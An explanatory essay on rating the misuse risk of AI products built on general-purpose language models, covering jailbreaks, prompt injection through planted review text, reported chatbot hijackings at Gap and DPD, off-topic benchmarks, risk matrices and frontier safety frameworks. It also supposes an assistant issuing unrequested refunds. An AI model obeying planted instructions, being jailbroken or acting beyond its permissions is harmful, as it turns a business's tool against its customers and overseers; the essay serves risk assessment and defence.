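# Rating the misuse risk of AI features built on general-purpose language models

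## General-purpose models, deployed features and jailbreaks

A misuse risk rating is a written judgement of how much harm people could do by deliberately misusing an AI model or a product built on one. Companies usually express it as a level such as low, high or critical. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and a misuse rating applies that definition to intentional harm.

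A feature is a product function that runs on a general-purpose model, which is a language model that can do many kinds of task. The product does not use most of these abilities. For example, a shop's website might have a support assistant that answers customers' questions about parcels, returns and opening hours. The model behind this feature could also translate a contract, explain organic chemistry or write a computer program, and the shop has to consider those abilities too.

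### Why the assistant can do more than the shop asks of it

A general-purpose model gets its breadth from the very large and varied body of data that its developer, the company that trains it, feeds it. When the model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, so a shop that wants to answer questions about parcels pays for access to a finished model instead. The shop then adds standing instructions, called the system prompt, which the model receives along with the customer's messages.

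Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, divide such instructions into policies, which define the questions the assistant should take, and a response style, such as polite or concise. Neither kind of instruction removes anything from the model. The paper describes a large set of requests allowed by general safety rules and, within it, a smaller set allowed by the product's own rules. A request for help with chemistry homework is in the larger set but not the shop's, while a request for help with a chemical weapon is in neither.

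Lei and colleagues tested how well instructions keep a model to its intended tasks. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt listed allowed and forbidden topics, rules for resisting manipulation and a fallback reply. They then asked each assistant 3,351 harmless factual exam questions that fell outside its job, once plainly and once reworded to look relevant. The results below are for English.

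| Model | Accepted questions within its job | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 8% | 78% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 70% | 4% |

Developers have since released stronger models, so the exact numbers are out of date. The differences between models still matter, because a shop with a busy chat window has a reason to pick a cheaper model, and the cheaper models did worse. Answering one disguised question also made some assistants less likely to refuse later ones. After a human-resources assistant built on Llama-3.3 did so, its refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from 99.6% to 53%, though the rates for assistants built on Mistral and Gemma models barely changed. When the researchers appended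 a reminder of the system prompt to each customer message, Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions rose from 4% to 85%, but Gemma-3 (27B)'s acceptance rate for legitimate questions fell from 74% to 37%.

Lei and colleagues treat a harmless off-topic answer as a sign that safety guardrails are failing. Questions about I-beams and algebra are a poor test of that because general safety rules permit them, and an assistant that explains algebra to a shopper may still decline to explain a nerve agent. The experiment does show that a topic limit is an instruction that competes with whatever the customer types.

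People have reportedly used several companies' chatbots for tasks outside their intended purpose. According to The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, someone got the assistant on the clothing retailer Gap's website to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. The reporters then found that the chatbot of Glean, an AI search company, would say how much vodka to buy for a party and answer requests for medical and legal advice. CX Foundation (2026) describes shoppers steering Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, away from its purpose. Developers also reportedly used Pepper, the ordering assistant of the restaurant chain Chipotle, to write code. However, Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* attributes Pepper to an older conversation system and not to a ChatGPT-type model, so it is unclear what produced the code.

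A jailbreak matters even for a modest feature, such as a shop's support chat, because whoever gets past the safeguards can use the underlying model's abilities, including those the feature doesn't need. The shop can limit those abilities by choosing a weaker model. It can also withhold tools, so that the assistant can describe a refund but not pay one. However, a support chat is often open to anyone who visits the site, while a model developer's own service may require an account.

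### Developers and deployers

The shop in this example is a deployer, the organisation that offers the feature to users. A developer that runs its own public chat service is also a deployer. Often another company comes between the developer and the deployer. Gap's assistant, for example, ran on software from Sierra, a start-up that supplies such assistants to many businesses. Bengio and colleagues call a company that builds on other companies' models a downstream developer.

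The EU's AI Act divides the roles slightly differently. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces the Act's definitions. A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Under that wording, a shop that commissions an assistant and launches it under its own brand could be both. The Act also defines "intended purpose", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" separately, so the drafters plainly expected people to use systems in ways the provider hadn't specified.

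The split affects any rating because each company has only part of the relevant knowledge. The developer has tested what the model can do and trained it to refuse certain things. The shop knows who its customers are, what the assistant can access and what people type into it. Bengio and colleagues observe that limited information sharing between such companies makes it hard to tell which risks are most likely or most serious.

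### Misuse, malfunction and off-topic use

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a model to cause harm. Someone who has the shop's assistant draft messages for a fraud is misusing it. A misuse rating does not cover the many other things that can go wrong with the assistant.

In one example from early 2026, a customer phoned Woolworths, Australia's largest supermarket chain, to reschedule a delivery and gave a date of birth when the company's assistant, Olive, asked for it. Olive then began to talk about its mother, who it claimed was born in the same year. CX Today's *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses* reports that Woolworths was removing "scripted, quirky" banter, which suggests that a person had written some of it. No one had attacked the system, and Bengio and colleagues would class this as a malfunction, the failure of a system to operate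 as its developer or user intended. They also count loss of control, in which a system operates outside anyone's control, as a type of malfunction. An assistant that began issuing refunds no customer had requested would be a small example of a model acting on its own.

The University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026) compares Olive with an incident at the parcel firm DPD in January 2024. A customer who could not locate a parcel asked DPD's chatbot to write a poem criticising the company, then to swear. It did both, and DPD disabled it. The article attributes both incidents to inadequate oversight, which is a fair criticism of the companies. The cases differ for a misuse rating, though, because the DPD customer acted deliberately and the harm was embarrassment.

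*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) calls much of this use "off-topic" prompting and distinguishes it from jailbreaks, which explicitly seek harmful or disallowed content. Off-topic use can still cost a shop money or lead it to give medical advice by accident. Joseph DeMarco, a lawyer Gizmodo interviewed about the Chipotle incident, compared it to taking too many free samples of cheese spread. A misuse rating should give such use little weight.

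### What a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Jailbreaking overlaps with misuse, but researchers also jailbreak models to find weaknesses, and a fraudster may not need a jailbreak if the request looks like ordinary business correspondence. Companies also use the word loosely. Sierra said that a "bad actor" had tried to jailbreak its clients' assistants, though the answers from Gap's assistant that became public were mostly just off topic.

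A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour. For example, it might get the shop's assistant to produce one kind of scam message but fail on everything else. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of prohibited behaviour, so its user can ask further harmful questions without finding a new jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives an example from ChatGPT's early days, when the same added text worked for questions about cyberattacks, weapons and prohibited sexual content.

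This distinction can have large consequences. In June 2026, outside researchers reportedly jailbroke Anthropic's newly released model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", but the US government took it seriously enough to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew the model from public use. Reach is only one of several factors in a jailbreak's severity.

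### Why refusals can fail

A model learns to refuse much as it learns everything else. In refusal training, the developer uses examples and human feedback, rather than a rule for every case, to make declining the more likely response to a harmful request. The model learns an approximate boundary between requests to answer and requests to decline, and applies it to requests that were not in its training. Better data sharpens the boundary, as CNAS explains, but no model generalises perfectly. Bengio and colleagues go further, arguing that even a perfect training signal would not guarantee the right behaviour in every new context.

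Developers collect successful attacks and train the model to withstand them. But they need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers can keep looking for new ones. Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate of attacks has been falling but remains relatively high.

Making the model refuse more often can also block harmless requests. A teacher and an attacker can use the same facts, and a shopper who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix needs a clear answer. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards to be cautious and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests (false positives). A shop that made its assistant similarly cautious would refuse to help some paying customers.

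### Prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the safeguards, whereas in prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material that the model will read. For example, if the shop's assistant summarises product reviews, a reviewer could hide an instruction in one of them. A customer who then asks for a summary has done nothing wrong and may well be the victim. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* attributes the weakness to language models' lack of a built-in separation between instructions and data.

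*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts prompt injection with an older attack on databases. It suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can trick into using its powers for the outsider's benefit. This makes the assistant's powers the main concern for the shop. A planted instruction can do more damage through an assistant that can change delivery addresses than through one that can only talk. Prompt injection and jailbreaking are distinct attacks, but IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* notes that an injection can carry a jailbreak. A rating based only on hostile customers leaves out the risk from reviewers who plant instructions.

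### The safeguards a request meets

If somebody wants to request working malware through the shop's chat window, access rules first determine whether they can send the request at all. A developer may offer a capable model only to customers whose identity it has verified. The shop may have no such rule because it wants to help anyone with a late parcel.

The request then reaches the model, which should decline it because of refusal training. Filters, also known as safety classifiers, are separate, smaller models that block requests or answers they classify as harmful. They can check the customer's message before the main model processes it and the answer before the customer sees it. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective against misuse, but note that they need extra computing power and that some attacks defeat them.

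Monitoring comes last. It means reviewing traffic and accounts, during or after use, to find and act on misuse, for instance by closing the account of someone who keeps asking for malware. It can catch patterns that aren't visible in any single message. It works less well where customers don't have accounts.

Engineers call this arrangement defence-in-depth, and its value depends on the layers being independent, so that one can hold when another fails. According to EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, Sierra told The Information that its abuse detection had stopped attacks on more than a dozen clients' assistants but missed the one on Gap's because Gap's guardrails had been "inadvertently misconfigured". If that account, which is the vendor's own, is right, one faulty setting disabled two protections. The developer's tests of the model could not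 have found this fault, so deployers also need to test the assistant with the settings it will have when customers use it.

### What the rating decides

All these safeguards cost money and some annoy customers, so a company can use the rating to decide how much of each a feature should get. The clearest published examples come from the safety frameworks of large AI companies, which Bengio and colleagues summarise as they stood in late 2025.

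| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| How much testing | G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, adds red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) from the second of its four levels |
| Who may use it | Naver, a South Korean internet company, may limit a system with an identified risk to authorised users |
| Which safeguards apply | OpenAI requires safeguards and security controls once a model reaches High |
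| Who must approve it | The chip maker NVIDIA requires a business unit leader's approval at the fourth of five levels and an independent committee's at the fifth |
| Whether it launches | Meta does not release a model it rates High, and stops development of one it rates Critical |

Most of these frameworks concern models, and harms on the scale of biological weapons or major cyberattacks. A shop deciding about a support assistant faces a smaller question, which is closer to what Cohere, a developer that sells to businesses, considers. Cohere assesses the likelihood and severity of harm in context and adapts its safeguards to how a customer uses the model. A developer may therefore rate a model as high risk while a shop, looking at what its customers normally do, rates the assistant built on it as low risk.

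## Rating a feature by its intended use

The shop rates its assistant as low risk based on what customers will use it for. Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue for rating the application in this way in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*. They define a hazard as a potential source of an adverse outcome, such as a swimming pool, and a harm as the outcome itself, such as the drowning of someone who can't swim. The risk from one hazard can vary with the application, so a model's false statements may pose a high risk when people ask it about politics and a low one when they ask it for fiction.

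In the shop's case, the model's ability to write persuasive messages is a hazard, and a stranger losing money to fraud is a harm. The size of the risk depends on who can open the chat window and what the assistant lets them do. Derczynski and colleagues consider general lists of AI harms too broad, and the documentation of a single model too narrow, to determine the risk of one product, so someone has to assess each application.

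### From a list of harms to a level

Companies usually make that assessment in five steps.

1. They list the harms that misuse of the feature could cause. The main danger here is leaving something out, and Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, describe checklists and experienced specialists as two ways to reduce it.
2. They give each harm a severity and a likelihood, often on five-point scales.
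3. They combine the two, either by multiplying the numbers or by looking up the pair in a grid called a risk matrix.
4. They subtract something for the safeguards. What remains is the residual risk.
5. They assign a level and decide whether it is acceptable. For general-purpose AI, Gipiškis and colleagues call the judgement of acceptability arguably the hardest part, because it is partly moral and no established standard supplies the answer.

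The company then changes the product or its safeguards and goes through the steps again, and it should keep doing so after launch.

Hall and Atherton (2024), in *Generative AI Risk Management Resources*, offer a draft scheme that follows this pattern. They adapted its tables from an older guide by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Their matrix looks like this:

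| Likelihood | Very low impact | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Very high impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (over 100 times a year) | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| High (10 to 100 times a year) | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Moderate (1 to 10 times a year) | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Low (less than once a year, more than once in ten years) | Very low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
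| Very low (less than once in ten years) | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

Low impact means minor harm to individuals or minor financial loss. High impact includes deaths, life-threatening injuries and major financial loss.

### An invented example

Suppose the shop multiplies severity by likelihood and rates a product of up to 5 as low, 6 to 12 as medium and above 12 as high. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The assessor considers a customer who gets the assistant to draft a fraudulent message. She scores this 2 for severity and 2 for likelihood, so the product is 4 and the rating is low.

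A colleague then points out that a jailbreak would let the same customer use everything the underlying model can do. The assessor raises the severity to 4 and leaves the likelihood at 2. Multiplying the two now gives 8, which is a medium rating.

The assistant, its customers and its safeguards are the same in both versions. The rating changed because the assessor considered a different harm. It would change back if she judged a jailbreak less likely than ordinary misuse and lowered the likelihood to 1. It would also change back if the shop used Hall and Atherton's matrix, in which low likelihood and high impact (the second and fourth of five levels) give a low risk. So two companies could agree on every judgement about the assistant and still rate it differently.

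### Known faults of risk matrices

Multiplying the scores treats ranks as if they were quantities. An event with a likelihood score of 4 is more likely than one with a score of 2, but not necessarily twice as likely. On Hall and Atherton's scale, an event at the second level happens between once in ten years and once a year, while one at the fourth happens 10 to 100 times a year. Moving from the second level to the fourth therefore raises the frequency about a hundredfold but only doubles the product. The problem is worse for severity, because there is no natural unit in which a death is a fixed multiple of a minor loss.

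Hall and Atherton also attach scores of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 to their levels. They combine levels using a table, which is better than multiplying the scores. Multiplication would give the jailbreak in the example 16 instead of 8, and would give any catastrophe in the lowest likelihood band a risk of zero.

A lookup table avoids the multiplication but still has coarse bands. On the 100-point version of the same scale, moderate impact runs from 21 to 79. The edges of the bands can also put two risks in the wrong order. For example, one kind of misuse might kill someone nine times in ten years, while another causes significant but not life-threatening injuries eleven times. The matrix above would rate the deadly one a low risk and the other a moderate one. Hall and Atherton describe a low risk as one where an incident would have a "limited adverse effect", which poorly describes a misuse that kills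 people.

The standard critique of risk matrices is Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (*Risk Analysis*, 2008). Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He also found that matrices can lead to worse decisions than chance when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Misuse of a shop's chat assistant plausibly fits this pattern, with many people trying to embarrass the shop and very few seeking help with a serious crime.

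The likelihood of misuse is mostly a guess for a new feature. An insurer can consult decades of records on burst pipes, but the shop has no such records for its assistant. Attackers also react to what they learn, so an unused jailbreak could become common within days of someone posting it online. In 2024 comments on draft US guidance about misuse, the American non-profits CDT and Data & Society observed that misuse depends on which malicious people have access, what they want, and what resources and knowledge they already have. The shop knows little about any of this, but it could at least record a range for the likelihood. In the invented example, multiplying a severity of 4 by a likelihood of 1 to 3 gives a score of 4 to 12, which corresponds to a rating of "low or medium".

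Subtracting points for safeguards can make a rating less accurate by counting the safeguards twice. For example, an assessor might choose a likelihood of 2 because the model usually refuses, then take off another point for refusals. Scoring the feature first as if it had no safeguards would prevent this, although few people have seen a commercial model without any.

Matrices are still useful. Filling one in makes a team write down the possible harms, and a more elaborate calculation for a parcel assistant would rest on the same guesses. A matrix can also separate clearly trivial risks from clearly serious ones, but it's a poor tool for deciding cases near a boundary, such as the one between low and medium.

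### When the level decides the testing

The boundary between risk levels matters more when the level also determines how much testing a system gets. In Hall and Atherton's scheme, a low-risk system gets only model testing, which is largely automated and uses standard sets of questions. A medium-risk system also gets red-teaming, and a high-risk system gets both, plus structured experiments and human feedback.

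Hall and Atherton reserve people's time for the medium and high levels because automated tests are cheaper. This is sensible if the first rating is right, but a feature wrongly rated low skips the test most likely to reveal the mistake. Hall and Atherton also warn that model tests cannot establish whether a risk exists in the real world.

Suppose a company has wrongly rated ten features as low risk. Suppose also that model tests would expose one such error in ten, and that red-teaming would independently expose six in ten. The company should expect to find one of its ten mistakes with model tests alone, and six or seven with both methods.

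The errors that go uncorrected will also tend to be ratings that are too low. If a company wrongly rates a feature as high-risk, testers spend weeks on it, find little, and give the company grounds to lower the rating. A feature wrongly rated as low-risk doesn't get that testing. A company can reduce this bias by having someone briefly attack every feature before rating it, or by red-teaming a random sample of its low-rated features. Testing the sample would also let the company estimate how often its low ratings are wrong, which it cannot learn from the matrix.

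### How public schemes rate uses

The EU's AI Act is the most prominent law that sorts AI systems by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices as an unacceptable risk, including social scoring. High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applicants' CVs and deciding who can get a loan. Limited-risk systems are mainly subject to transparency requirements, and the remaining systems pose minimal or no risk.

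Amendments in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service has since updated, attributes the delay for high-risk systems partly to missing technical standards. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one of the standards had appeared in its final form. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) covers the transparency duties. The dates are now as follows:

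| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to disclose that people are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Ninth prohibition, on sexual imagery without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as sorting CVs | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

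Answering questions about parcels is not one of the listed high-risk uses, so the shop's main duty under this scheme would be to make clear that customers are talking to a machine. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a system whose purpose matches none of the listed uses cannot count as high-risk under that list. A jailbreak would not change the category, because the category depends on the intended purpose. Even reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the European Commission's page defines as a departure from that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour, falls outside it. A shop would therefore be mistaken to treat "not high-risk" under the Act as evidence of low misuse risk.

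However, a provider can't choose its category simply by declaring a narrow purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, consider everything the provider publishes, including its advertising. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose will include those uses, especially where the system's capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes it. A shop that advertised its parcel assistant with the slogan "ask me anything" would have a weaker claim to a narrow purpose.

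The draft guidelines also treat linked systems as one if together they serve a high-risk purpose, according to Mondaq's summary. This approach also suits misuse ratings. An assistant that reads customers' messages and a separate program that pays refunds might each look harmless, but an attacker will care about what they do together.

The Act directly covers unintended misuse in one area. Its ninth prohibition applies to systems designed to produce sexual imagery without consent and, as Mondaq notes, to systems that a provider puts on the market without reasonable measures to prevent it. A harmless intended use therefore doesn't exempt a general image generator that lacks those measures.

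NIST's generative AI profile, a voluntary guide from July 2024, instead sets out risks and suggested actions. It mainly covers governance, testing before deployment, the origin of content and the disclosure of incidents. TLDR Responsible AI's *NIST AI 600 1 GAI Risk Management Framework* lists twelve risks, including information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and says that a risk can arise in a model, a system or a wider ecosystem. This distinction suits the shop's problem better than a list of uses, since the weapons knowledge is in the model and the refund tool is part of the system. But a company that wants a risk rating has to add one itself, as Hall and Atherton did when they aligned their tiers with the draft profile.

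Canada's federal government sorts projects that automate administrative decisions about people into four levels. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before automating, and the score determines the level. Level I covers decisions with little or no impact, whose effects are brief and reversible, and Level IV covers those with very high and irreversible effects. At the two highest levels, a human has to make the final decision. The questionnaire also awards points for mitigation, and a department that earns at least 80% of them gets a 15% deduction from its raw score. This deduction is the fourth step of the usual method written as a formula. The fixed percentage keeps assessors from subtracting whatever they like, but it does not depend on how many bad outcomes the safeguards prevent.

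These schemes mainly concern what happens when people use a system for its intended purpose or another recognisable one. For deliberate misuse, large developers usually assess what harm the model could enable and set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. A deployer who rates only the intended use needs some other reason to think the model's other abilities don't matter.

### The argument behind a low rating

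Assessors seldom write that reason out in full. For the shop's assistant, it would consist of five premises:

1. People will use the feature for its purpose.
2. Whatever they could get by misusing it is available to them anyway.
3. Refusals and filters stop most attempts at misuse.
4. Monitoring catches the rest in time.
5. All this covers all of the feature's traffic and stays true.

The premise about purpose is a reason to score likelihood low. The premise about availability is a reason to score severity low, because the shop's assistant adds little if a fraudster can get the same text from any free chatbot. Refusals, filters and monitoring justify the subtraction for safeguards. The premise about coverage lets the shop give the whole feature a single level.

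A low rating can still be correct when one of its premises fails. If customers use the assistant for algebra homework, they are using it outside its intended purpose, but no one is harmed. If a few people get past the filters, the rating may still hold because what they obtained was already on the first page of a web search. But each failure makes the rating depend more on the remaining premises, and a gap in coverage weakens those premises too. For example, even a good filter can't prevent misuse over the phone line if it checks only the website's chat.

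### Will people use the feature for its purpose?

Most people will probably use a shop's chat window as intended, for example to ask about a late parcel. Publicly reported cases of other uses, such as those of Gap and DPD, don't show how common those uses are. Lei and colleagues' off-topic experiment is evidence of what a determined user can do, but not of how many such users there are.

But a premise about typical customers supports a low rating less than it seems to, because the assessor needs to know how many attempts at serious misuse there are and how many succeed. The percentage of well-behaved customers doesn't give either number. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assistant handles a million conversations a year and customers keep to its purpose in 99.9% of them. That leaves 1,000 conversations outside the purpose. If one in twenty of those is an attempt at serious misuse,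 the shop faces 50 attempts a year, which would put attempts at the second-highest likelihood on Hall and Atherton's scale.

Well-meaning users also use features in unintended ways. CEE Legal Matters, a trade publication for lawyers, discusses a hypothetical company whose staff use Microsoft's Copilot assistant to screen CVs although Microsoft's policy forbids it. A lawyer in the article calls the relevant provisions of the AI Act a potential "massive time bomb". Under these provisions, whoever changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider.

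A more basic objection is that a feature's intended use does not limit what it can do. If the assistant can explain how to make something dangerous, it can do so on a retailer's website as well as anywhere else.

A defender of use-based ratings can reply that a feature includes limits on the assistant as well as an intended use. The shop decides which tools the assistant has, which data it can read, who may use it and how many messages each person can send. These limits operate outside the model, so a jailbreak doesn't remove them.

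The reply works for some harms and fails for others, and the way to tell them apart is to ask what an attacker needs.

 

Each of Derczynski and colleagues' risk cards records the conditions that have to hold before a harm can occur, including the access and resources it requires. The shop's limits are sorted in that way below.

| Limit on the assistant | Misuse it hinders | Misuse it leaves open |
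|---|---|---|
| No access to payments | Fraudulent refunds | Drafting a fraudulent message |
| Access to help pages only | Extracting other customers' records | Asking for dangerous general knowledge |
| Open only to people with an account | Anonymous attempts by strangers | Misuse by a customer, or through a stolen account |
| A cap on messages per person | Producing scam messages in bulk | Getting a single harmful answer |

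The limits work well against harms that require the assistant to act, read private data or work at scale, but they do little against a harm that needs only one answer from the model's general knowledge. For that kind of harm, the shop can choose a weaker model. Otherwise, the shop's low rating depends on whether the answer is available elsewhere and whether refusals and filters would block it.

The premise is better stated as a claim about the product than as a prediction about customers. A tester can check that the assistant can't move money, has no access to personal data and stops after 30 messages, but can't check before launch whether customers will ask about parcels. A claim about the product also makes it clear when the rating has expired, because the shop will know if it gives the assistant a refund tool.

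### What a developer's assessment tells a deployer

The shop didn't train the model, and it may hope that the developer's published assessment covers whatever its own rating leaves out. The shop can learn from such an assessment what the model was able to do in tests, how often it refused harmful requests and which weaknesses the developer knows about. It lacks the staff and access to find out most of this itself.

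An assessment of the model can't tell the shop how risky the finished assistant is. CDT and Data & Society give two reasons why such assessments often fail to predict an application's risks. One is that the developer may have measured something that doesn't matter in the product. For example, a developer might test for manipulation by checking how readily a model agrees with its users, which matters little if the product only sets reminders. The studies they cite for this mismatch are about bias, so extending the point to misuse is a reasonable inference, not a direct finding.

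Their other reason, that deployers' changes to a model can weaken the safeguards the developer tested, has more direct evidence. Fine-tuning, which is further training on the deployer's own examples, can do this even when the examples look harmless. A shop that fine-tuned its model on old customer-service transcripts to get the tone right could end up with an assistant that refuses less often than the model in the developer's report. Some ways of writing prompts can have a similar effect without retraining. This research dates from 2022 to 2024, and newer models may be less affected, but a shop can find out only by testing the version it has changed.

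CDT and Data & Society therefore want testers to work under realistic conditions. If the product will have a filter, the test should include it, and if the model will be able to search the web or run code, it should have those tools during the test. A developer can do this for its own chat service, but not for thousands of shops whose tools and settings it has never seen.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) proposes that each organisation take on the assessments for which it has substantially better information or ability than others in the chain. Under this rule, the developer would test for dangerous knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks, and report the results to the companies that build on its model. The shop would test what the assistant can do with its tools and data, and keep track of who uses it.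 Both need to look for foreseeable misuse, because the developer knows more about what attackers try against models and the shop knows more about what attackers would want to steal from a shop.

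## Rating a model by the harm it could enable

The developer of the shop's model doesn't know that the model will answer questions about parcels, so the developer can't rate it by its intended use. Large developers instead ask what a capable and malicious person could do with a model.

### From a threat model to a launch decision

Most of these developers follow a similar method. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, compares developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include thorough testing of a model's abilities, conditions for halting development, and oversight from inside and outside the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how the steps fit together.

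OpenAI starts with a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm and how an AI model would help them. It tracks an ability closely only if five conditions hold. There must be a plausible route to the harm and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be severe, beyond what people could do with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A scam against one of the shop's customers is far below that threshold.

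OpenAI then tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using its highest settings and the best supporting software, to approximate what a skilled attacker could get out of it. It runs automated tests first, and chooses in advance what score on each would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. Slower studies, such as red-teaming by specialists or laboratory trials, can follow. OpenAI treats even the best result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

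An internal Safety Advisory Group compares the test results with the capability thresholds, which are written descriptions of dangerous abilities. It also considers how reliable the tests were.

If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards cover every plausible known route to the harm. For misuse, it can argue that attackers can't get the ability out of the model, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that the people with access won't misuse it. The first two claims are similar to the shop's premises about refusals and monitoring, which led to its low rating, but OpenAI suggests ways to check them, such as measuring the resources testers need to find a jailbreak and the time staff take to fix one.

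The advisory group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's chief executive or a designee decides whether to launch. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI defines two levels in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or, with equipment, completes the making of a regulated or new biological threat without human involvement |
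| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | With tools, finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected critical systems without human involvement, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
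| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

The third area is more about the pace of AI research and human control of it than about misuse. In the other two areas, a High model needs protection against theft and safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could create new routes.

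OpenAI once had "low" and "medium" levels, but dropped them in April 2025 because they had played no practical part in its work. A model below High therefore has no level, which doesn't mean it is low risk. Because the comparison is always with 2021, a model could count as High in biology even if a free rival already gives the same help, so the level doesn't measure what the model adds today.

### Anthropic's thresholds and Risk Reports

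Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, matched levels of ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In May 2025 it activated the third level, ASL-3, which mainly protects against chemical and biological misuse by people with fairly modest resources and expertise.

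Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced much of this arrangement in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic now assesses chemical and biological misuse against two thresholds, CB-1 for non-novel weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. This division is similar to the one between High and Critical in OpenAI's biology row.

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes what Anthropic's models can do, how people might misuse them and which safeguards are active, then rates the overall risk in words, such as "low". The rating is a judgement of the risk that remains after safeguards, so a model could have the abilities in CB-1 and still be rated low if Anthropic believed that its filters and monitoring would stop nearly everyone who tried to use those abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective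 from 8 July, keeps the Risk Reports and includes rules for their external review.

### Two other ways to draw the line

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. For malicious use, it set a limit on how often the model answers restricted requests, which had to be less than 1 time in 20. This is easy to check, but it measures the model's behaviour with its safeguards on and says little about what a jailbreak would release. A model that knows almost nothing about weapons and one that knows a great deal could get the same score.

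A 5% answer rate may also give little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again, but attackers also learn from their failures.

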